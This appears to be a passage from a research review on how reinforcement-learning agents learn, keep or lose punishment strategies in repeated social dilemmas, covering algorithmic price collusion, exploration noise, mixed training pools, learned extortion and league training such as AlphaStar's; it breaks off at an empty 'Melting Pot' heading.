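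Another of their objections concerns the forced-deviation test. Suppose seller A ignores the other seller's defections but, after defecting itself, defects once more. Seller B punishes a defection for one round and cooperates again after defecting itself. Both cooperate after mutual defection. If the test forces A to defect, both sellers defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. A therefore loses from defecting at any discount factor above about 0.27, which looks exactly like effective punishment. If the test forces B to defect, A keeps cooperating and B gains. A careful test therefore has to force each agent to defect in turn.

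Other researchers doubt that the price wars serve to punish defection. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed aggressive price wars also after price rises. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that sellers can learn punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, because a seller that deviates punishes itself. In a conference abstract, Lambin attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning and calls the apparent punishments spurious.

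In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes price rises, so punishing them is compatible with genuine collusion. But they admit they find it puzzling that such punishment would be learned by trial and error. The critics' argument is stronger, and it is supported by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who saw price cuts after forced price rises.

### More exploration, more cooperation and less

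In a game with two actions and one round of memory, researchers can read an agent's whole strategy from its Q-table instead of inferring it from price wars. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, using a prisoner's dilemma that pays 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 to the exploited cooperator. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, at 32, 40 or 48 and the discount factor at four values from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, they trained 1,000 pairs of agents, then measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds with exploration and learning turned off. They compared the results with human play in earlier laboratory studies and in new sessions with 240 participants.

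The length of exploration depended on ν, the expected number of times an agent would reach a given table entry through random moves alone before exploration faded out. The main runs used ν = 20, and a longer schedule used 1,000. Another set of runs started like the main ones, but the exploration rate ε never fell below 0.05. At the main runs' decay rate, ε reaches this floor after about 130,000 of the billion training rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in the more patient settings.

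| Discount factor | R | Fading, ν = 20 | Fading, ν = 1,000 | 5% floor | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 32 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 39.1 | 19.5 | 3.3 | 79.7 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 66.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 37.8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 55.4 | 84.7 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 87.8 |

More exploration raised cooperation where patience and the payoff for cooperating were both high, and nearly eliminated it elsewhere. With less exploration (ν = 20), humans cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 settings, and the difference was significant in eight. With more exploration (ν = 1,000), the algorithms cooperated significantly more than humans when the discount factor was 0.95 and the payoff for cooperating was R = 40 or 48. Giving the algorithms two rounds of memory widened that lead to between 12 and 14 percentage points.

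The payoffs explain part of the pattern. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains 50 − R immediately and loses R − 25 a round later. At R = 32, the gain is 18 and the loss is 7, so the punishment cannot deter defection at any discount factor. The strategy therefore cannot be an equilibrium at R = 32, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one at a discount factor of 0.95. At R = 40, the punishment deters defection if the discount factor is at least 0.67. Under the formula from den Boer and colleagues, this threshold rises to 0.78 when the partner explores at ε = 0.05.

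Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore still an equilibrium at R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.90, but the agents cooperated only 3.3% of the time with the floor. As in the two-price game, a strategy can withstand noise and still be hard for learners to find.

Exploration also changed which strategies produced the cooperation. With ν = 20, R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64% of agents learned a strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one defects in a round when the other cooperates, it gets 50 instead of 48, and both defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway.

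The agents miss this gain because it is small and because it depends on the estimated value of the state after a lone defection, which goes out of date as exploration fades. At R = 40, agents that make the same mistake lose 10 points instead of 2, and only 9% of agents learned the strategy.

Win-stay, lose-shift became more common as ν increased. Averaged over the four settings with R of at least 40 and a discount factor of at least 0.90, it was the most common strategy at ν = 100 and above. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers in a simplified market play this strategy.

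With the 5% floor, win-stay, lose-shift again became more common in the most cooperative settings, but so did unconditional cooperation, while tit-for-tat declined. This would make sense if trembles teach agents the true value of punishing. Practice reinforces punishment under win-stay, lose-shift, but tit-for-tat agents lose reward when they punish an accidental defection, so they can learn to stop. Lasting exploration was meant to preserve punishment, but it may have removed it in some pairs.

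Cooperation also depended on whether agents kept the same partner. In the main runs, each agent met the same partner throughout training. Restarting the game at random intervals with the same partner changed little. But when ten agents switched partners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with R of at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger, which agents with a fixed partner almost never learned.

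One likely reason is that agents in a group keep meeting defectors. Against an unconditional defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round and gets 12 each time it does, while grim trigger cooperates only once. Training also lasted longer in the groups, and Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much of the difference comes from the longer training.

### The cost of noise

These cooperation rates don't include the reward that agents lose while an exploration floor applies, because Kasberger and colleagues switched exploration off before measuring. The loss is easy to calculate for two agents with the same strategy and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

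Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate until one of them trembles. They then take turns defecting until another tremble leads either back to cooperation or on to mutual defection. Over a long run, each of the four outcomes takes up a quarter of the rounds, and the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A lower error rate makes each phase last longer but leaves the shares unchanged, so any error rate above zero lowers the long-run average payoff by the same amount.

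Under win-stay, lose-shift, a tremble lowers the pair's total by 1 point in that round (5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3) and by 4 points in the next round, when both defect, for an average loss of 2.5 points per agent. If each agent trembles in 1% of rounds, a tremble occurs about once every 50 rounds, and the average payoff per round falls by 0.05 to 2.95.

Grim trigger breaks down just as often, but it recovers only if both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, a one-in-10,000 event. The pair therefore spends 99.5% of its time in punishment.

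| Strategy of both agents | Average payoff, 1% trembles (ε = 0.02) | Average payoff, 2.5% trembles (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Always defect | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Among the three punishing strategies, the ones that cope best with noise deter least. The most robust, win-stay, lose-shift, never quite deters defection at these payoffs. Lasting exploration therefore sacrifices little payoff only in games where a brief punishment is enough. Contrite tit-for-tat would ease this trade-off. It deters as well as ordinary tit-for-tat and averages about 2.98 with 1% trembles, but an agent has to remember who defected first, because it can't always tell from the last round alone.

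Exploration lowers scores less in short games. Two tit-for-tat agents with 1% trembles cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first slip, so in ten-round episodes most pairs never start to retaliate. A designer can also turn exploration off when training ends, which freezes the learned response and restores the full 3 points per round. If learning continues without exploration, the agents once again stop visiting the sanction state, and their response to it can drift.

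Trembles also expose agents mostly to one kind of defection. With 1% trembles, an agent that means to cooperate defects three times in a row by accident about once in a million rounds, so its partners practise responding almost entirely to isolated slips. These slips would have ended without punishment, and in that case the reform condition favours letting a defection pass.

In sequential social dilemmas, random actions rarely produce defection. Stripping a patch of apples in Harvest takes a series of purposeful moves, but firing the fining beam takes only one action. If agents have ten actions to choose from and ε is 0.02, each agent fires by accident about twice in a 1,000-step episode. Five agents therefore fire about ten stray shots, and each shot that hits someone lowers the collective return by 51 points.

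## Training pools that include defecting partners

A designer can also keep defection in play by choosing whom an agent trains with. Suppose an agent spends a share λ of its training steps with partners whose policies never change, and a sanction state s takes up a share d_F(s) of those steps. The state's overall visitation frequency then satisfies

$$d(s) \ge \lambda\, d_F(s)$$

however cooperative the agent's other partners become. If a tenth of the steps are with partners that always defect, the agent faces a defection in about a tenth of its steps or more. Trembles at a rate of 1% provide a tenth as many. But the agent would do badly to treat its cooperative partners like the defectors, so it has to infer from their behaviour which kind it is facing.

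### Individuals that cannot cooperate

Biologists used a natural version of such a pool to explain why unconditional cooperators don't gradually replace reciprocators. In *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) argued that *phenotypic defectors* can prevent this. These individuals carry genes for cooperation but cannot cooperate, for instance because they are sick or very young. Natural selection cannot remove them by favouring cooperative genes, so reciprocators always meet some individuals they benefit from refusing to help. Lotem and colleagues considered help based on reputation, and Sherratt and Roberts made a similar argument in 2001 for pairs that meet repeatedly.

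The size of the effect can be calculated in the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. Let λ be the share of phenotypic defectors. A reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator earn the same with every other kind of partner. With a phenotypic defector, the unconditional cooperator loses c every round, while a reciprocator that forgives a defection with probability φ loses φc on average. The reciprocator therefore earns λ(1−φ)c more per round on average, and this advantage is zero only if there are no defectors or it forgives every defection.

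This works because the reciprocator punishes by withholding help, which saves it c. If it instead had to give up k to impose a fine that never changed the target's behaviour, it would fall behind by λk. Training with the same defectors would then eliminate the use of fines, as the reform condition implies.

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) reports simulations in which individuals help those with a record of helping. Adding phenotypic defectors increased cooperation, but letting individuals choose their partners increased it much more, from 52% to 96%.

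### Mutation as a supply of defectors

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) simulates populations of 100 individuals playing repeated donation games. An individual that revises its strategy adopts a random one with a probability called the mutation rate. Otherwise, it tends to copy individuals that earn more. Mutation rates of 1% to 3% worked best for cooperation when strategies depended only on the partner's last move, and 3% to 5% when they depended on both players' last moves. At these rates, cooperation was common even when the benefit to the recipient was less than twice the cost to the donor. Very rare mutations produce little cooperation in that range.

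A smaller version of the model had only three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. With c at 70% of b, mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6% gave roughly 90% cooperation. Below 0.4%, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect, cooperation stayed high at low mutation rates too, because the population could no longer drift towards unconditional cooperation, which had allowed defectors to spread.

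Unlike fixed defectors, mutation also keeps introducing reciprocators into a population of defectors, where they sometimes become numerous enough to do well together. But above a mutation rate of about 10%, cooperation drops steeply, because always defecting earns the most among random strategies. The variation helps even if individuals do not inherit it, as in a training pool where the designer supplies the unusual partners from outside.

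### Cooperation from a pool of random strategies

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents in such a pool. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. These are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

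Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed random policy. A random policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Learners were not told whom they faced, but their networks could use the whole history of the game so far.

A learner that always cooperated would see its random partners in this pool defect in half their rounds on average, and so would face defection in at least a quarter of all its training rounds. Most of these partners also reward defection, since always cooperating earns more than always defecting over a long game against only about 7% of them. Punishment makes some of them more cooperative and others less so, and the two effects cancel out across the pool. To make a partner more cooperative through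 punishment, a learner has to work out which kind it has met.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. PPI trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favors the moves that turn out well.

With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other in results averaged over 10 random seeds. When Weis and colleagues removed the random policies from the pool, the learners ended in mutual defection. For PPI, this removal also affected the data used to pretrain the network, but for A2C it changed only the pool.

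The learners also ended in defection when the random policies stayed in the pool but each learner was given its partner's identity. At the start of the game, the network received a random partner's cooperation probabilities, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner. With this information, a learner can keep a separate policy for other learners. Its training against them then resembles training without the pool, and it doesn't need to test its partner and adapt during the game. Cooperation therefore required both varied partners and uncertainty about which partner a learner faced.

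### From best replies to extortion to cooperation

To trace the cause, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random policies. The agent learned to recognise a partner's strategy and switch to a good reply within the same game. This is *in-context learning*, in which the network's behaviour changes as the record of play grows, even though its parameters stay fixed during the game.

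They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gains. For example, suppose it cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 3/7 per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The extortioner earns 2 − 5/7 = 9/7, three times as much as its partner. In the experiment, the extortioner's reward was about 0.9 with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.

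Extortion relies on punishment. The frozen agent adapts within the game, so the extortioner can change the agent's later behavior in that game by withholding cooperation. An in-context learner is therefore a responsive partner in the sense of the reform condition, and the extortioner benefits before the game ends.

Next, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a formula that helps explain why, although it covers only strategies that respond to the partner's last move. Let a partner's reciprocity r be its probability of cooperating after cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after defection, which is its forgiveness φ. If an agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, its partner cooperates in a share φ + rx, and the agent's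 average reward is

$$b(\varphi + r x) - c x$$

Each additional unit of cooperation therefore loses the agent c and returns br, so the agent gains by cooperating more if r exceeds c/b. The extortioner in the example has a reciprocity of 5/7, which exceeds the c/b of 1/2, so two such extortioners each gain by cooperating more. At first they do so by forgiving defections.

The last stage, the full mixed pool, combines these pressures. The random partners keep the learners adaptable within each game, which makes them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other push them towards cooperation. Midway through this training, before the learners had settled on cooperation, they tried to extort each other early in a game and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against random partners that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

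The stage with two extortioners was less reliable under A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

### Whether the learners still punish

Weis and colleagues measured how learners behave with each other and how they adapt to fixed policies, but did not report a forced-deviation test on two learners that had come to cooperate. The high rate of defection against random partners does not show whether the learners punish defection, because defecting is a good reply to most random partners whether or not the partner defected first.

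The pool also gives learners little practice with the defection that matters most, a sudden one by a partner that has cooperated for a long time. If a learner cooperates throughout a game with a random partner, the partner first defects within ten rounds in 95% of games and after round 50 in 1 in 200. Because the network takes the whole game into account, it can respond differently to an early defection by an erratic partner and a late one by a reliable partner. Reward then shapes the response to the early defection hundreds of times for each time it shapes the response to the late one.

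The practice that learners do get with one another may also make them more lenient. By the formula above, forgiving a defection increases the learner's reward whenever the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. A fixed defector has zero reciprocity, so each act of forgiveness loses c. Training with highly reciprocal partners therefore weakens this kind of punishment, while training with fixed defectors strengthens it.

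In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, agents in cooperative populations ended up close to a generous tit-for-tat strategy that forgives a fraction 1 − c/b of defections, which was half in the main experiments. This strategy still punishes defection, but only enough to cancel the gain from it, so a partner earns the same average reward whatever it does.

### Naive learners and learned extortion

The idea that extortion can lead to cooperation comes from an earlier experiment in which the responsive partners learned between games instead of within them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) mixed two types of agent. A *naive* learner remembers only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. A *learning-aware* agent remembers many consecutive games, so it can observe how its behaviour changes its partner's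 policy.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even if they started out always defecting. When two learning-aware agents trained against each other after learning to extort, they began to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate in a pool with both types, but they kept defecting in a pool of only learning-aware agents. Each pool experiment used 32 seeds. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the pool without naive learners failed to reach cooperation because its agents never saw a partner learn, and so had no evidence that punishing or rewarding a partner would change its later behaviour.

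These experiments used exact gradients and strategies with one round of memory. Meulemans and colleagues then repeated them with neural networks and hidden identities. A naive learner updates on a batch of B parallel games, so a single action changes its update by only about 1/B. Their method compensates by crediting each action with the later rewards from all B games. Learning-aware agents trained this way cooperated with each other and extorted naive partners. With an older training rule that gave too much weight to the current game, the whole group learned to defect despite the mixed pool.

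After the learning-aware agents start cooperating with each other, they still extort naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they guided naive partners towards cooperation over a series of games and exploited them near the end. In a two-player version of Cleanup, agents trained against naive learners left more of the cleaning to those learners. The naive learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods, because the water was cleaner and the agents spent less time attacking each other.

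Agents in this game can punish by zapping, which temporarily freezes the other player. In the mixed pool, learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less often as training went on. Zapping could have declined because the threat of it deterred defection, or because the agents became less ready to zap.

Extortion can also ruin cooperation between capable agents. An older algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, computes how a partner would change its policy over future updates and chooses its own policy accordingly. Agents cooperated when they looked only a few updates ahead, but when they looked far ahead, both earned little because each tried to extort the other and neither gave way. Meulemans and colleagues found this by training a new naive learner against one of these agents, which had appeared to simply defect but extorted the learner into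 cooperating.

### Defecting first, then reciprocating

Agents that expect defectors may treat every new partner as a defector. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied 20 Q-learners that played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each episode lasted 20 rounds. After every round, either agent in a pair could leave, and agents without a partner were then paired at random. Agents had no information about a new partner's past, and they used one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

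Within 100 episodes, nearly all the agents had learned to defect against new partners. Cooperation in later rounds took far longer to develop. By five million episodes, most agents defected in the first round, stayed with their partner anyway, and then either played tit-for-tat or always cooperated. Many also left a partner that defected in a later round. Both agents cooperated in about 75% of rounds. Agents that were paired at random and could not leave their partners learned to defect.

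Here the agents' own behavior keeps the sanction state on path, since every new pair begins with defection. The agents learned to tolerate that first defection, which makes sense because nearly all of them commit it and a replacement partner would too. A later defection is more informative about the partner, and leaving then can be worth another first round of defection. The agents thus responded to the same defection differently depending on when it occurred, much as the reform condition would suggest.

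When two new partners both defect in their first round, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. About a quarter of the agents changed partners after each round, so about a quarter of all rounds were first meetings. With defection in those rounds, the population's maximum cooperation rate was close to 75%. When Russell and colleagues gave agents separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, most learned to defect in both of the first two, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes.

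### Which partners to include

The evidence favours a pool that contains both learners and a wide range of fixed policies. Training with only learners ended in defection in the experiments of Weis and colleagues, as did training with only learning-aware agents in those of Meulemans and colleagues. An agent trained only with random policies became good at adapting to its partners, which made it easy to extort. Weis and colleagues split the games evenly between learners and random policies, but their results do not show that this ratio is best.

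Some of the useful variety can come from differences in how fast the agents learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that followed the gradient of their own reward. When all learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, they reached generous tit-for-tat, because slow learners with high reciprocity kept it while the rest of the population turned to defection. Wolfe and Plotkin then moved random parts of these populations away from their cooperative strategies, in 500 simulations for each type. The populations with varied rates always recovered, and those with a uniform rate never did.

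Changing partners can also help. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) report that randomly pairing selfish learners within a population raised rewards. However, matching Q-learners with strangers has mostly led to defection.

Too many fixed defectors make cooperation unprofitable for an agent that treats all partners alike. Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis gives a rough limit for populations in which nobody forgives. If a share λ of partners always defect and the rest have reciprocity r, an agent that always defects gains by becoming more reciprocal when

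$$(1-\lambda)(br-c)(1+r) > \lambda c$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, defectors can make up to two-thirds of the pool if everyone else plays tit-for-tat. If everyone else resembles the extortioner with a reciprocity of 5/7, the limit falls to 42%. An agent that can recognise defectors can cope with more of them.

Costly fines require a different balance of partners. If a pool is split evenly between cooperative learners that tremble in 1% of rounds and fixed partners that defect in half of theirs, the learners commit only about 2% of all defections. In the earlier example of the reform condition, an agent that could not tell partners apart gained by punishing only if responsive partners committed at least 28% of defections. Such an agent would learn to stop fining in this pool, even though it often saw defections. Adding more fixed defectors would make the problem worse by lowering the learners'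 share further.

Random policies also take up a large share of training. The PPI network learned from 200,000 games between random policies before it played any of its own, and then from 30 batches of 20,000 games. If half the games in each batch were against random policies, then about 500,000 of the 800,000 games involved at least one of them. Yet this training includes few late defections by trusted partners. A designer who wants to preserve punishment could add partners that cooperate for a long time, then defect, and return to cooperation only after being punished. These partners would produce the missing sanction state and reward the agent for punishing in it, and they would take less training time than a large number of random strangers. They would have to start defecting at unpredictable times, or the agent could learn to recognise the script and punish only when it does. The designer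 could avoid writing such scripts by hand by training exploiters to look for defections that go unpunished.

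## Leagues: training against agents that look for weaknesses

In a league, some agents learn the task while *exploiters* train only to find and profit from weaknesses in the others. The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which outranked 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. These matches have no cooperation to protect, because one player's win is the other's loss, but a player's unused defences can fade for the same reason that unused punishments do.

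### AlphaStar's league

An agent that trains only against its current self can forget how to beat strategies it no longer uses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that prefers rock switches to paper, then scissors, and eventually back to rock.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league that prevents this by keeping old opponents. It regularly saves frozen copies of its learning agents, whose parameters never change again. Over 44 days it accumulated almost 900 players. Twelve agents kept learning throughout, in three roles:

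| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen players (50%), and past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against earlier copies while the exploiter wins less than 20% of the time | After every saved copy |
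| League exploiters | 6 | All frozen players | After a quarter of saved copies |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, even if its strategy would fail against other players. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or reaches its time limit, the league saves a copy. The exploiter then starts again from a policy that imitates human players, which pushes it to look for a different weakness. League exploiters search for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

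In a smaller comparison, main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1540 to 1693. League exploiters raised it further to 1824.

### How matchmaking brings back a forgotten response

Main agents meet frozen opponents more often if they tend to lose to them. If x_B is the agent's estimated chance of beating opponent B, the probability of drawing B is

$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

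where the sum covers all candidate opponents and a larger p favours difficult ones more strongly.

Suppose an agent beats each of 100 frozen opponents 95% of the time, and p = 2. Each opponent then gets 1% of the games. If the agent forgets how to respond to one opponent's attack and its win rate against that opponent falls to 30%, that opponent's share rises to 66%. Once the agent relearns the response and its win rate returns to 95%, the share falls back to 1%. The shares depend only on win rates, so nobody has to detect the forgotten response.

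Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for plain self-play and between 69% and 71% for three schemes that used frozen opponents. Choosing those opponents at random prevented forgetting about as well as favouring difficult ones, so most of the reduction in forgetting came from keeping old opponents. Favouring difficult opponents produced stronger agents, with a rating of 1273 compared with 1143 for random selection.

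Leagues need a lot of compute. Each of AlphaStar's 12 learning agents used 32 specialised chips for the full 44 days, and nine of the 12 were exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a smaller league, with one main agent and four exploiters, steadily improved its agent but had much less strategic variety. Huang, Wu and colleagues made exploiters much better at finding weaknesses by giving them specific goals. A designer concerned with punishment could likewise give exploiters the goal of defecting at particular moments, such as after long cooperation.

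### What counts as losing when interests partly coincide

When two agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each earns 3 points per round and neither wins, so the matchmaker needs a score other than wins. An obvious choice is the reward an agent loses when its partner defects. The table compares this loss with the defector's own gain, using long games against a partner that always defects.

| Points per round | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always cooperates |
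|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss compared with mutual cooperation | 2 | 3 |
| Defector's gain compared with mutual cooperation | −2 | 2 |

The agent's loss stays high even if it punishes every defection, because no agent can average more than 1 point against this partner. A matchmaker that used this loss would keep scheduling games from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

Measuring how far the agent falls short of its best reply would avoid that problem but create another. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to exploit it, so a tit-for-tat agent paired with one falls 2 points short in every round. The matchmaker would then give it practice at exploiting cooperators.

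The defector's gain is a better matchmaking score because it is positive only where defection increases the defector's reward. As the agent learns to deter a defector, they play each other less often, and if the punishment fades, they play more often again. Calculating the gain requires a comparison game in which the same partner cooperates, much like the comparison run in a forced-deviation test. Matchmaking only determines how often the sanction state occurs, while whether the agent learns to punish there depends on how the exploiter behaves.

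### What exploiters teach

An exploiter that tries only to hurt its partner can make training useless. In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent also helps the exploiter, but where interests overlap, the exploiter can hurt its partner by ruining the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. In a cooking game, older methods trained agents to do badly with certain partners, and those agents blocked the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

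The remedy is to allow an exploiter only policies that are a best reply to at least one possible partner. The exploiter trains for its own reward alongside a *manipulator*, an extra agent that steers it towards policies that expose the victim's weaknesses. The manipulator does this by calculating how its behaviour will change the exploiter's next update.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour. Agents trained against unrestricted exploiters scored zero. Agents trained against restricted exploiters scored 0.65 in training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two later attacks. Agents trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against the stronger attack.

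These agents succeed or fail together, so the experiment doesn't test punishment. The restriction would also rule out few behaviours in a repeated social dilemma, because always defecting is a best reply to a partner that always defects, and for almost any other behaviour we can imagine a partner that would reward it.

An exploiter that seeks its own reward has no reason to sabotage itself, but it can still teach an agent to always defect. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent plays games of exactly 20 rounds. An exploiter can cooperate until round 20 and then defect, when the agent can no longer punish it. The agent's best defence is to defect in round 20 as well. The next exploiter then gains by defecting in round 19, and the process can continue until nobody cooperates. Ending games at random would remove the known last round in which an exploiter can safely defect.

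A frozen exploiter that keeps defecting whatever happens is a fixed defector, so training against it discourages costly fines.

A league can also produce a more useful opponent, one that defects once and continues only if it is not punished. Suppose a share u of the league's players never punish, the others play tit-for-tat, and 50 rounds remain. Against a player that never punishes, the exploiter gains 2 points per round, or 100 in total. Against tit-for-tat, it scores 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 1. Testing the partner therefore raises the exploiter's expected score if 100u > 1 − u, which is true when u is above about 1%.

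Such an exploiter is a responsive partner even after the league freezes it, because it changes its behaviour within the game. An agent can restore cooperation by punishing the defection, and earns nothing for the remaining rounds if it doesn't. League exploiters are more likely than main exploiters to learn this behaviour, because they play against both old players that punish and old players that don't.

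### Courthoud's retraining test

Courthoud ran the equivalent of one round of exploiter training on the kind of pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues had studied. Two Q-learning sellers trained together until their prices settled above the competitive level. Courthoud then froze one seller's strategy, reset the other's exploration rate to 100%, and let it learn again. The retrained seller found a more profitable strategy. When the frozen seller always charged the competitive price, retraining brought no gain.

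Courthoud's explanation is that sellers test only brief deviations late in training, when two random moves in a row are very rare. A seller that undercuts by chance therefore usually returns to its learned strategy in the next period, which may mean joining a price war. It learns that undercutting followed by a price war is unprofitable, but not whether undercutting followed by something else would be profitable.

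In theory, checking one-step deviations is enough, but only if the seller estimates the value of every state correctly. These sellers had little recent experience of the states that follow an undercut. Retraining gave one of them that experience and revealed gaps in the frozen seller's punishments. So a punishment can pass a one-period forced-deviation test and still fail against a planned series of moves.

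Courthoud takes the result as a sign that the sellers' strategies are not subgame perfect, which would require them to be best replies in every situation, including those that never arise. The opposite result would not show that the strategies are subgame perfect, because retraining tests only whether the frozen agent deters its partner. A frozen grim-trigger agent, for example, carries out its threat no matter how much reward it loses. Checking whether reward supports the threat would require a second experiment, in which the punisher learns again while its partner keeps creating sanction states.

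The test also doesn't show how the frozen seller would have adapted. A league would let it train against the retrained seller, but the simplest defence against undercutting is to lower prices permanently. That would end the cooperation instead of repairing the punishment.

Courthoud also tried a less demanding version that retrained a seller on records of past play, using only the latest observation of each price in each situation. The seller again switched to lower prices, but when both sellers' prices were visible, its profits did not rise significantly.

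### Best-response training in social dilemmas

Few studies directly test full leagues in social dilemmas. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a position paper, points out that games in which players' interests partly conflict are already used to test AI agents, and proposes training agents in them too. The closest experiments use only parts of a league.

In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), an agent trains against a "detective", a network that learns to maximise its own reward against many versions of the agent. Before acting, the detective examines how likely the agent is to take each action in various states of the game. This could overcome the central problem of unused punishments. If the detective examines states that follow a defection, it can predict the punishment and cooperate, so the punishment affects the agent's reward even though the sanction state never occurs. The method has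 worked in the Coin Game, a small social dilemma, but it requires access to the agent's policy and a detective that chooses suitable states to examine.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents in all three. These agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI that tended to cooperate too readily.

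Piche and colleagues then made two changes. In a fixed share of games, the agent played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, as in a simple league without exploiters. They also replaced the advantage in the policy-gradient update with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

Here A¹ is the agent's own advantage, A² is its partner's, and β sets the weight of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected, and training then favours actions that help the partner. If the agent has done worse than expected, training favours actions that hurt the partner, which makes punishing more attractive after a defection.

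The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these agents and trained a greedy learner against it, much as Courthoud had done. The learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and moved towards cooperation. This is the best evidence so far that punishments can survive an opponent that searches for weaknesses. However, storing old versions of a greedy agent would mostly add more opponents that defect, so the added term probably contributed more to this result than the stored opponents did.

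### Melting Pot

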